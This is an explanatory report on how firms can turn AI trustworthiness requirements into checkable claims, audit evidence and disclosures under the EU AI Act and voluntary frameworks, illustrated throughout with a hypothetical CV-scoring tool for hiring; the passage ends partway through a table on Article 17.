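# Turning trustworthiness requirements for AI systems into audit evidence and disclosures

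## What the requirements say and which of them are law

Trustworthiness requirements are the qualities that governance frameworks require of an AI system, such as robustness, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. Governments and expert groups have been drawing up lists of them since the late 2010s. Because nobody can inspect a system for fairness directly, the firm behind it has to turn the word into a claim that evidence could support or refute. The firm must also collect that evidence (test results, logs, documents, interviews) and disclose the relevant part to customers, regulators and the people the system affects. An auditor, who may work for the firm or come from outside, then assesses the claim and the evidence against stated criteria.

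Suppose a software vendor builds a tool that scores job applicants' CVs and sells it to an employer, whose recruiters interview the top-ranked applicants. The applicants never see the tool, and the recruiters know little about the data behind it. Every major framework includes requirements that apply to a product like this, but only some of them are law. The European Union has the most comprehensive statute, but the part that matters most for hiring does not apply until December 2027.

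### Three voluntary lists

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines with seven requirements. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, credit the group with laying the groundwork for the EU's later law. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted five AI principles the same year and revised them in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, which names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Firms have no legal duty to follow any of these three documents.

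| Quality | EU expert group (2019) | NIST framework (2023) | OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended, withstanding faults and attacks | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Part of the human rights principle |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Part of the human rights principle |
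| Openness | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability |
| Answerability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic | Part of the human rights principle |
| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

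The three lists overlap so much that a vendor able to show its CV tool is robust, secure, private, fair, transparent and accountable would cover most of each. NIST addresses human oversight and environmental effects in its recommended practices rather than as separate characteristics.

NIST and the expert group differ more on validity. NIST makes it the base for the other characteristics, whereas the expert group puts accuracy under robustness, where a reader can easily miss it. This matters in hiring because a CV tool may resist attack, leak nothing and score men and women alike while its scores are unrelated to how well anyone does the job.

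None of the documents sets a threshold, so each reader has to decide how large a gap between groups counts as unfair and how many errors a robust system may make.

### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Verma and colleagues distinguish between these words, which people often use interchangeably. The distinction determines what a vendor has to produce.

Transparency means that those who need information about a system's design, data, behaviour and use can get it. The vendor of the CV tool meets this requirement by giving the employer a document that describes the training data, the kinds of job the tool was tested for and the error rates found.

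Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a system reached an output. For example, a recruiter might learn that an applicant scored 41 out of 100 because the tool found no forklift licence and gave little weight to experience abroad.

Auditability means that an independent party can check a system, and the processes around it, against set criteria. The CV tool is auditable if the vendor has kept every version of the model and a log of what each version scored. An outsider can then rerun last March's applications and compare the shares of women and men that the tool put through.

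A system can have any one of these without the others. If the vendor publishes the whole model and its training data, anyone can inspect them, but a large neural network contains no readable reason for a score of 41. If nobody logged which version ran when, auditors also can't establish what the tool did to last year's applicants. Another vendor might give reasons for every score and keep everything else secret. Each reason can sound sensible to the recruiter even if the tool marks women down across thousands of applications, because no single explanation reveals that pattern.

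A model can be auditable even if it is closed and no one can explain how it works. Verma and colleagues define auditability so that it applies "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". Under a confidentiality agreement, an auditor with the logs and the means to run test CVs could calculate selection rates without understanding how the model produced any score or disclosing anything to the public.

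In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Reporters obtained scores through public records, compared them with what defendants later did, and found bias against defendants of colour. The maker replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure of bias, a kind of dispute that tends to arise when an audit has no agreed criteria.

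Openness still helps the auditor. An auditor may see from the logs that rejection rates differ between groups, but somebody has to understand the model at least partly to know what to repair. The expert group's guidelines place explainability under transparency and auditability under accountability, so a firm that works through the seven headings will find both terms as subheadings.

### How the AI Act turned the lists into duties

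The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but are subject to the most extensive duties. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, which carries almost no duties.

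An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, for which the Commission's overview gives the example of CV-sorting software. Annex I covers products already regulated by EU safety law, such as medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

A vendor whose system falls within a listed use can argue that it poses no significant risk, but must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. This exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, and scoring people from their CVs is profiling, so the vendor of the hiring tool should plan for the full set of duties.

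The Act splits those duties between provider and deployer. The amended definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority in the course of professional activity. Here the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that puts its own brand on the tool, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties as well. The Act also applies to providers and deployers based outside the Union if the system's output is used within it.

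Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider has to meet them:

- **Article 9:** run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- **Article 10:** govern the training, validation and testing data, which includes examining them for bias.
- **Article 11:** write the technical documentation before sale and keep it current.
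- **Article 12:** build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- **Article 13:** give deployers instructions and enough information to interpret the output and use it properly.
- **Article 14:** design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output or stop it.
- **Article 15:** achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it.

Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements. The Act calls this procedure conformity assessment. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body, so the vendor of a CV tool does its own. Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list of duties, mainly to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. A breach by either party can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual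 turnover.

Only some of the requirements on the expert group's list became law. Human oversight, robustness and transparency each have an article in the Act. Fairness has no article of its own and enters through the bias checks in Article 10 and the fundamental-rights risks in Article 9, neither of which sets a numerical limit on disparity. Privacy stays mostly with existing data protection law, which the Act leaves in force. Environmental well-being became a subject for voluntary codes of conduct. Verma and colleagues find no specific rules or techniques in the Act for achieving explainability, which leaves vendors to propose their own.

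### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The Act applies in stages, and in July 2026 the EU changed the dates of the most important ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have begun. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

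| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; EU and national governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content |
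| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

Article 13's transparency rules cover what the provider tells the deployer, while Article 50's cover what the public is told, for instance that a voice on the phone is a machine or that a picture is synthetic. A CV tool that ranks documents without interacting with applicants falls outside Article 50. If the vendor adds a chatbot that questions applicants, the duty to tell them they are dealing with a machine applies today.

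Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards, guidance and the setting up of national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. They also removed machinery from the Act's main regime. Equivalent requirements are due under the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028.

The date of a product's first sale can matter as much as the calendar. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules reach a high-risk system that was already on the market before its start date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. One unit lawfully sold in time is enough to shelter later units of the same type and model. The exemption covers operators, a term that includes deployers, so the employer benefits along with the vendor. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and the bans apply to everyone.)

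An employer that buys a CV tool in 2028 may therefore legally receive a product with no conformity assessment behind it, so it should ask the vendor when that model first went on sale. The exemption's value will depend on what authorities treat as a significant change. A vendor that rebuilds its model every few months may find it hard to rely on the exemption.

### Harmonised standards

A provider cannot test for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU usually addresses this kind of problem with a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that it cites in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. For AI, those are the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, according to the European Commission's request for the standards. Following a standard is optional,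 but proving compliance another way takes more work and the outcome is less certain.

The Commission made its original request in May 2023 to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. Work sped up over the following winter. By February 2026 the responsible committee, JTC 21, had a final version of a guide to how the planned standards fit together, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

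As of October 2026, one standard had been published, on quality management systems for providers, and the rest were still in development. It gives the vendor of the CV tool limited help because quality management, the subject of Article 17, concerns how the firm organises its work. The vendor still has no finished harmonised standard to follow for data governance, human oversight or robustness. A published standard creates the presumption only once it is cited in the Official Journal, and the Parliament's briefing mentions no such citation so far.

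There is also a dispute over how the standards are drafted. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that drafters face discretionary choices about how the design and use of high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights. For a hiring tool, one such choice would be which bias test to use. Outsiders have trouble following the work because all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which refers readers to their national standards bodies for details.

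In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group said the Commission had done too little to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. It had already questioned the Commission directly. According to the Commission's reply in the Ombudsman's inquiry, they met in January 2025 to discuss the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

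The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her view that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still asked for more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a news item of 27 November, leads with that request, and the decision adds a series of suggestions. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, which can encourage CEN and CENELEC but does not run them. Firms preparing for December 2027 should not count on seeing much more of the drafts than they do now.

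### Voluntary frameworks and US rules

A vendor that sells only outside the EU can treat the lists as guidance. No regulator enforces the NIST framework, and it has no fines or pass mark. It becomes legally binding mainly when a customer writes it into a contract.

US states and cities have instead passed laws on particular uses of AI. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against applicants and to require them to give notice of its use. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk systems in 2024, closer to the European model, but postponed it before it took effect.

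An employer in New York City that relies on the CV tool to choose candidates already needs a recent bias audit. An employer in Paris is subject to a far more demanding statute, but until December 2027 the employer's protection against a badly built tool comes from general equality and data protection law and any promises it can get from the vendor.

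## Turning each requirement into a claim that can be checked

To show that a CV-scoring tool is "robust", a vendor has to replace the word with a claim it can test, such as that correcting the spelling in a warehouse applicant's CV rarely changes the score by more than five points. The word alone can't be proved because it sets no conditions or pass mark. To arrive at a testable claim, the vendor has to decide whose harm counts, which duty applies, what to measure and how much error to accept. An auditor who disputes the result will usually be disputing one of these decisions, so the vendor should write them down as it makes them.

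### The seven steps

The published methods described below differ in detail but follow roughly this order:

1. Describe the use and list the people it could harm.
2. Pick the requirements that matter for that use.
3. Find the legal duty behind each requirement, if there is one.
4. Write a claim that names the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the threshold.
5. Choose a test that the claim could fail.
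6. Name the record that the test will leave.
7. Decide who may see the record, and in how much detail.

Suppose the employer wants to use the CV tool to fill warehouse jobs. The people at risk are mainly applicants whom the tool ranks too low. Some applicants are more exposed than others, such as those with career breaks, foreign qualifications or CVs in a second language. People whose old CVs are in the training data are also at risk. If the vendor lists only risks to itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers, it may miss all of these people.

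The list of harms determines which requirements matter. Fairness is central for a hiring tool, for example, but irrelevant for a camera that checks car bodies for scratches. A firm that drops a requirement should record why, since an auditor will ask. The legal duty then shows which requirements the firm can't drop and whether the provider or the deployer has to meet them.

Writing the claim is the hardest step. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary platform that screens job applications. The team in the example asks recruiters, data scientists, lawyers and regulators about their concerns, then turns each concern into an entry in a specification. One entry requires a plain-language explanation with every model decision, and another covers how the system performs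 when its inputs are disturbed.

Neither entry is a checkable claim yet. A tester could confirm that every score comes with some text, but the entry doesn't require the text to be correct or understandable to a recruiter. The robustness entry doesn't specify which disturbances count or how much performance loss is acceptable. Villamizar and colleagues use the example to illustrate a planned method, and they describe the translation of such requirements as underexplored.

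The threshold needs a justification, which can come from a law or contract, the consequences of a mistake, or the process the tool replaces. For example, if two recruiters reading the same CV disagree a fifth of the time, that rate is a realistic threshold for the tool. The vendor also has to set the threshold before it runs the test, because afterwards it can always choose one that the tool passes.

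Deciding early who will read a report saves work. A test report that contains real CVs can't go to customers, so the vendor may need a full version for the auditor and a summary for the employer.

### Where the fundamental-rights impact assessment fits

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out the first step formally. Before first using a high-risk system, they must complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment that describes:

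- the process in which they will use the system;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those groups face;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, of the results.

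The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It therefore covers a city council that buys the CV tool to hire porters, but not a private warehouse company that buys the same tool. For listed uses such as hiring, the duty takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

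The assessment comes after the vendor's work and before the deployer's own tests. The vendor goes through all seven steps before sale, beginning with the risk management process in Article 9, and hands over instructions that report what it found. The deployer must consider this information when it identifies harms, and then adds facts that only it has. For example, a council may know that a third of its applicants write in a second language and find that the vendor tested no such CVs. That gap gives the council a new claim to test.

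Exempt employers may have to do much of this anyway. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment for profiling used in significant decisions about people. Where both duties apply, the deployer can build on the data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

### The CV tool, row by row

The table applies the steps to version 3.2 of the tool, which scores applicants for warehouse jobs from 0 to 100. The thresholds are illustrative, and no law sets them.

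| Requirement | Duty | Claim | Test | Record | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy) | Of applicants whom two recruiters both rate as qualified, at least 85% score above 60 | Compare scores with blind ratings of 1,000 CVs new to the model | Ratings, scores, data version | Employer, auditor |
| Robustness and security | Article 15 | Changes to spelling or layout move the score by more than 5 points in under 1% of CVs | Score 2,000 CVs before and after the changes | Paired scores, script that made the changes | Auditor; summary to employer |
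| Privacy | GDPR | Event logs hold no names, addresses or photographs, and CVs disappear after 12 months | Search a sample of logs; look for expired CVs in storage and backups | Search results, deletion log | Data protection officer, auditor |
| Fairness | Article 10 (bias checks); equality law | The impact ratio for women and men is at least 0.9 in every job group with 500 or more applicants | Calculate selection rates from live use | Counts by group, method | Employer, auditor, regulator |
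| Transparency | Article 13 | The instructions give the tested job types and the current error rate for each | Compare the instructions with the latest test reports | Dated instructions, checklist | Employer, recruiters |
| Human oversight | Article 14; Article 26 for the employer | Recruiters catch at least 80% of CVs that testers have deliberately misranked | Plant 100 errors in a training exercise | Exercise results, log of overrides | Employer, auditor |
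| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17 | For any score, the vendor can identify the model version and who approved it within five working days | Auditor picks 50 past scores at random | Version register, approvals | Auditor, regulator |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None; voluntary codes only | Scoring 1,000 CVs uses less than 1 kWh of electricity | Meter the servers during a normal week | Energy readings | Employer, public |

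(The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.)

Some rows give stronger evidence than others that the requirement is met. The validity claim compares the tool with recruiters, who also make mistakes and have biases. Job performance would be a better measure, but the employer only has performance data on the people it hired, and the tool's worst errors may involve rejected applicants. The transparency test can show that the instructions are correct, but not that anyone reads them. The energy figure covers only a small part of its requirement.

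A claim that fails its test still belongs in the file. If the claim fails because the impact ratio for night-shift jobs is 0.84, the vendor can repair the model or withdraw it from those jobs. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 after the test would make the claim pass without changing the outcomes for applicants.

### How published mappings were made

In *From Trustworthy Principles to a Trustworthy Development Process*, Hohma and Lütge (2023) looked for the duties that other organisations had derived from the expert group's seven requirements. *Operationalizing AI Governance* (Hohma, 2024), the dissertation that includes the article, reports that the search covered 155 organisations active in AI ethics. Only 45 had documents on responsible development, and only 14 had publicly available practical reports on obligations or measures. Hohma and Lütge coded those reports into obligations, derived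 measures that would fulfil them, and assigned the measures to stages of development. They also compared the measures with EU law, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

The resulting table lists 75 obligations, from 5 under human agency and oversight to 14 under accountability. Some are close to testable, such as enabling people to shut the system down or establishing a fallback plan. Others, such as "do more good than harm", would fit any product. Most of the measures are organisational, such as strategy, documentation and communication. Hohma concludes that many remain too vague to apply without details of the particular use. A vendor can therefore take its list of topics from this mapping but has to write the claims itself.

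The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, a German applied research institute, focused more closely on individual products. Its AI Assessment Catalog appeared in German in 2021 and in English in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). Developers can use the catalog to build a system, and assessors can use it to examine one. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

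A firm using the catalogue first profiles the application and its intended use. For each dimension, it then estimates how much damage a failure could do. *The why and how of trustworthy AI* (Schmitz, Akila and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several contributors to the catalogue, explains that only dimensions with relevant damage get a detailed risk analysis. The firm then states which remaining risks it would accept and turns that statement into criteria, preferably numerical ones.

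The firm then works in the opposite direction. It documents what it did to the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the system's operation, and uses that documentation to argue that the system meets the criteria. It draws a conclusion for each dimension and weighs any conflicts between dimensions before making a final judgement.

Schmitz and colleagues illustrate this with credit scoring. Fairness is relevant because a refusal affects someone's finances. Anti-discrimination law helps identify the groups at risk. The firm then chooses a measure, such as statistical parity, which compares approval rates between groups, and sets a target for it. It can correct the training data or adjust the outputs, and monitor the measure once the system is live. Researchers had proposed more than 20 fairness metrics, but no official body had said which to use for a given case or what result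 was acceptable.

There is little public evidence on how well the catalogue works. Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* reports successful tests in numerous pilot projects, but that is the institute's account of its own product.

A third approach starts from the legal text. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards*, searched the AI Act for clauses containing "shall" or "shall not". They split each clause into single requirements and linked these to the terms the Act defines. This produced 118 requirements for providers and 46 defined concepts, stored in a database that users can query. They aim to process technical standards the same way, so that a firm can see which legal duties a standard covers and which it does not.

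This would help the vendor at the third step, because a detail is much harder to overlook in a list of 118 items than under seven headings. Hernandez and colleagues checked their database with a tool that detects design errors and found only minor ones, but that doesn't establish that the links are legally correct. The enacted Act defines more than 60 terms, and the Digital Omnibus has since amended it, so a firm would need to repeat the extraction on the current text.

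### Requirements that resist measurement

Human agency and societal well-being produce the weakest claims. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed the literature on evaluating trustworthy AI and mapped the evaluation criteria to the expert group's seven requirements. They found a need to standardise the criteria and significant barriers to doing so. The Fraunhofer catalogue has no dimension for societal well-being. Schmitz and colleagues say it is unclear how to measure a system's explainability or the autonomy it leaves its users.

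Oversight is easier to test than autonomy because it leaves evidence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a child-protection audit in which researchers looked at whether social workers adjusted or kept their own risk scores relative to an algorithm's. An employer could likewise count how often recruiters override the CV tool, but the count is ambiguous. Recruiters who override 1% of rankings may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking. Planting errors, as in the table, distinguishes the two cases, at least for the kinds of error testers think to plant.

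Schmitz and colleagues point out that nobody can assess a system's sustainability without knowing where its electricity comes from. The same software can have quite different emissions in two data centres. The vendor can measure electricity use in its own tests, but it needs its hosting company's figures to make any claim about emissions.

Social effects are even harder to check because many appear only across a vendor's customers. If twenty warehouse employers in one region use the same tool, an applicant it misjudges may be shut out of all of them. No single employer can detect this. The vendor could count the applicants its tool rejects everywhere, but it would have to link people's records across customers, which creates a privacy problem.

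A firm has two honest options for such a requirement. The first is to make a claim about a process, for example that it consulted a jobseekers' organisation before launch and answered each objection in writing. An auditor can check that claim, but it proves only that the consultation took place. The second is to leave part of the row blank and say so, which is better than using an energy reading as evidence of the system's effect on society as a whole.

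### One word, several meanings

Documents also use the same word for different things. The expert group puts auditability under accountability, while the Fraunhofer catalogue puts it under transparency, along with information for users and explanations for experts. Hohma and Lütge's table lists access for auditors under transparency, auditability under accountability, and traceability under both robustness and transparency. A vendor that reports a pass on "transparency" could have checked its user manual, its explanations or its logs.

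The word "risk" causes more serious problems. *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021), a Fraunhofer study sponsored by Microsoft, compared four documents: the EU expert group's assessment list, the proposed AI Act, a German catalogue for AI cloud services, and a draft of the international standard for AI management systems, later published as ISO/IEC 42001. All four covered similar technical issues, but their terms were inconsistent and often lacked precise definitions.

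In the proposed Act, risk meant danger to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The draft standard defined risk more generally, so a firm could concentrate on effects on itself. Harm to outsiders was covered by an impact assessment, which a firm could carry out separately or as part of its risk assessment. A vendor that used the standard's definition and skipped the impact assessment could rate discrimination as a low risk because few rejected applicants sue, whereas the Act's definition would require it to consider harm to the applicants.

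Checkable claims remove much of the confusion between terms such as transparency and accountability. Once the vendor states that its instructions list an error rate for each job type, it matters less which term the claim falls under. Where a general term has to stay, the firm should define it once and use that definition in every document it gives the auditor.

### What audits examine

Davis and colleagues give the most detailed recent count of what audits examine. They searched six academic databases in November 2024, added 77 documents from their own collection, and screened 4,259 in all. They kept 58 that dealt with system integration, meaning how an AI model works with other components, other systems and the people around it.

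The 58 documents included 33 different qualities, with an average of seven per document. The table shows some of these qualities, with document counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Quality | Share of documents | Number out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 69.0% | 40 |
| Transparency | 56.9% | 33 |
| Accountability | 48.3% | 28 |
| Robustness | 48.3% | 28 |
| Lack of bias | 44.8% | 26 |
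| Fairness | 31.0% | 18 |
| Privacy | 19.0% | 11 |
| Explainability | 19.0% | 11 |
| Auditability | 12.1% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 6.9% | 4 |
| Oversight | 6.9% | 4 |
| Sustainability | 1.7% | 1 |

These figures show what researchers who write about system-level audits consider worth examining, and commercial auditors may have other priorities. They are shares of documents, not of audits that firms have carried out. About four in five of the documents are journal or conference papers, and nearly two-thirds propose or conceptualise a method rather than apply an existing one. The selection leaves out audits that look at a model alone. Healthcare accounts for about a third of the documents and hiring for 12.1% (seven documents).

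The categories also overlap. Bias, fairness and non-discrimination each have their own entry, so the 31.0% for fairness understates the attention that unequal treatment gets. Privacy overlaps only with security, at 20.7%, so its low share is harder to explain in this way. Autonomy and sustainability are among the lowest, and Schmitz and colleagues describe both as hard to assess.

The high figure for technical performance includes many documents that measured the model and reported the result as the performance of the whole system. Davis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Rismani and others in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

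The CV tool's model may rank clean text well while the software that reads PDF files scrambles CVs with two columns. Applicants who use that layout then get poor scores even though the model passed its test. A claim about the system should therefore cover the process from the file the applicant uploads to the list the recruiter sees.

Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Unless the employer has specified the claim and the test in advance, two auditors could both examine the CV tool for fairness and reach results that nobody can compare.

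### When requirements conflict

A firm can write a good claim for every requirement and still be unable to meet them all, because requirements can conflict. Schmitz and colleagues give two examples. Removing personal information from the training data protects privacy but can make predictions worse. If the data reflect past discrimination, a model that predicts them perfectly will also discriminate, so the firm has to give up some measured accuracy to treat people fairly.

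Logging creates a similar conflict for the CV tool. An auditor who wants to rerun old applications needs the CVs as well as the automatic logs that Article 12 requires, but the GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what the purpose requires. CVs contain addresses and work histories, and sometimes details of health or trade union membership. If the vendor keeps everything, a single breach could expose every applicant, but nobody could check whether the scores were right from the scores and dates alone.

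Most vendors will compromise. The log can record the score, the time and the model version under a code instead of the applicant's name. The CVs go into a separate encrypted store that only named staff and auditors can open, and the vendor deletes them after a fixed period. The codes still count as personal data as long as someone can link them to applicants, so this arrangement only reduces the conflict.

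The people affected don't always put privacy first. Hohma's dissertation includes a survey of 273 people in Britain and Germany about two versions of a contact-tracing app. One used personal details, such as how many people someone regularly met, to decide who should isolate, and the other treated everyone alike. Participants had more privacy concerns about the personalised version but thought it was fairer and rated it slightly better overall. Job applicants may feel differently from app users in a pandemic, but the result is a reason to ask them before deciding on their behalf.

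Technical analysis can measure what would be lost under each option but can't determine which loss to accept. Schmitz and colleagues want company policy to guide that decision, and suggest that a committee, such as an ethical AI review board, discuss trade-offs and be accountable for them. A small vendor may have only a product manager and a data protection officer, but they can do the same job if they have the authority to delay a release.

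Whoever decides should leave an entry that an outsider can follow. For the logging conflict it might read:

- Conflict: auditors need past CVs to rerun scores; data minimisation favours early deletion.
- Options: keep CVs for 36 months, keep them for 12, or delete them once the vacancy closes.
- Choice: 12 months in a separate encrypted store, with codes in place of names in the logs.
- Reason: in the past three years, every complaint about a score arrived within nine months.
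- Cost: after 12 months nobody can rerun an individual score, so a late complainant gets a weaker answer.
- Decided by: head of product and data protection officer, 4 March.
- Review: after a year, or after the first complaint that arrives too late.

Firms will be most tempted to leave out the line that states the downside of a choice. Without it, the auditor sees a retention period but can't tell whether the vendor considered an applicant who complains after that period ends.

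## Assigning responsibility, managing suppliers and budgeting

Before a firm can produce evidence, it needs a list of its AI systems, a named owner for each claim, a rule for approving releases and a route for reporting problems. Both the vendor of the CV tool and the employer that uses it need all of these. The employer also needs a contract that gives it access to the vendor's test results, because the AI Act gives customers few rights to see them.

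### Who does what

The inventory should cover every AI system the firm sells or uses, including tools that staff have adopted without telling anyone, known as shadow AI. Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, guidance from the German digital industry association, describes governance as a growing challenge for smaller companies in particular, and for any firm that relies on shadow AI or bought-in systems. The employer's entry for the CV tool might read:

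- System: CV scorer, version 3.2, in use since 12 January.
- Approved purpose: ranking applicants for warehouse jobs.
- Role under the AI Act: deployer; the vendor is the provider.
- Owner: head of recruitment.
- May switch it off: head of recruitment, or the HR manager on duty.
- Next review: 12 July, or on any new version.

The line on purpose has legal weight, because an employer that uses the tool for something else can become its provider.

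Each claim then needs an owner, who should be a person and not a department. A data scientist may run the fairness test, but the owner answers for the result and decides what happens if it is bad. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the European standard on quality management for AI providers, requires decision-making authority for every system the firm covers. One specific role must oversee risk management and the approval of risk controls. A vendor may outsource the work but stays responsible for it. (The final standard may differ from the draft in its details.)

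Before version 3.3 goes out, each owner confirms that the test supporting their claim was run on 3.3, since a pass for 3.2 proves little about a retrained model. Someone outside the product team then approves the release. Urgent security fixes can go out after a shorter set of tests if the vendor completes the rest within about a week.

Escalation is hard because the person who notices a problem rarely knows the law. Suppose a recruiter sees that applicants with foreign forklift licences always score below 30. Under the Act, a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so discrimination by the tool could qualify even though nobody is physically hurt. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it has reason to think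 normal use of the tool presents a risk, it must also suspend use.

The recruiter can't be expected to work this out, but can be given one name to contact. That contact needs the authority to stop the tool the same day. The vendor needs its own route, because the draft standard gives it at most 15 days to report this kind of incident to the authorities. The draft also describes an optional channel for staff to raise concerns confidentially, with protection from reprisals.

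### Where firms fall short

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports on one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Ten described siloed departments and gaps in communication, ten saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to have blind faith in third parties' compliance. Six raised all three problems. Only three mentioned AI councils or steering committees.

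The interviews suggest why ownership is often unclear. Some departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance, which they saw as paperwork that distracted from their main work. Technical staff worried about weaknesses in the system, while people in jobs such as marketing operations thought accountability belonged to the compliance department or the supplier. Thirteen of the 15 interviewees said firms were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks.

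Participants also said that bonuses often depended on goals such as certifying a system, which rewards staff for generous assessments. This is a good reason to have someone without such a bonus approve releases.

The interviews give some evidence of how responsibility gets lost, but the sample is too small and selective to show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and seven of the 15 participants worked for companies that sell software as a service. Only one worked for a firm with 50 or fewer employees. No machine learning engineers took part. None of the participants listed compliance or law as their job function, so the study includes complaints about compliance teams but not those teams' views.

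### What Article 17 requires

From December 2027, the vendor's arrangements must also satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This system consists of written policies, procedures and instructions for how the firm works. Article 17 lists 13 aspects, which the table groups by subject, using the amended text from Osborne Clarke.

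| Subject | What Article 17 requires | What the CV tool's vendor might have |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | A strategy that covers conformity assessment and changes to the system | List of duties with an owner for each; rule for classifying changes |
| Design and testing | Procedures for design, development and quality control; tests before, during and after development | Test plan with thresholds and dates |
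| Technical specifications | The standards applied, and other means of compliance where standards fall short | Reasons for choosing each bias and accuracy test |
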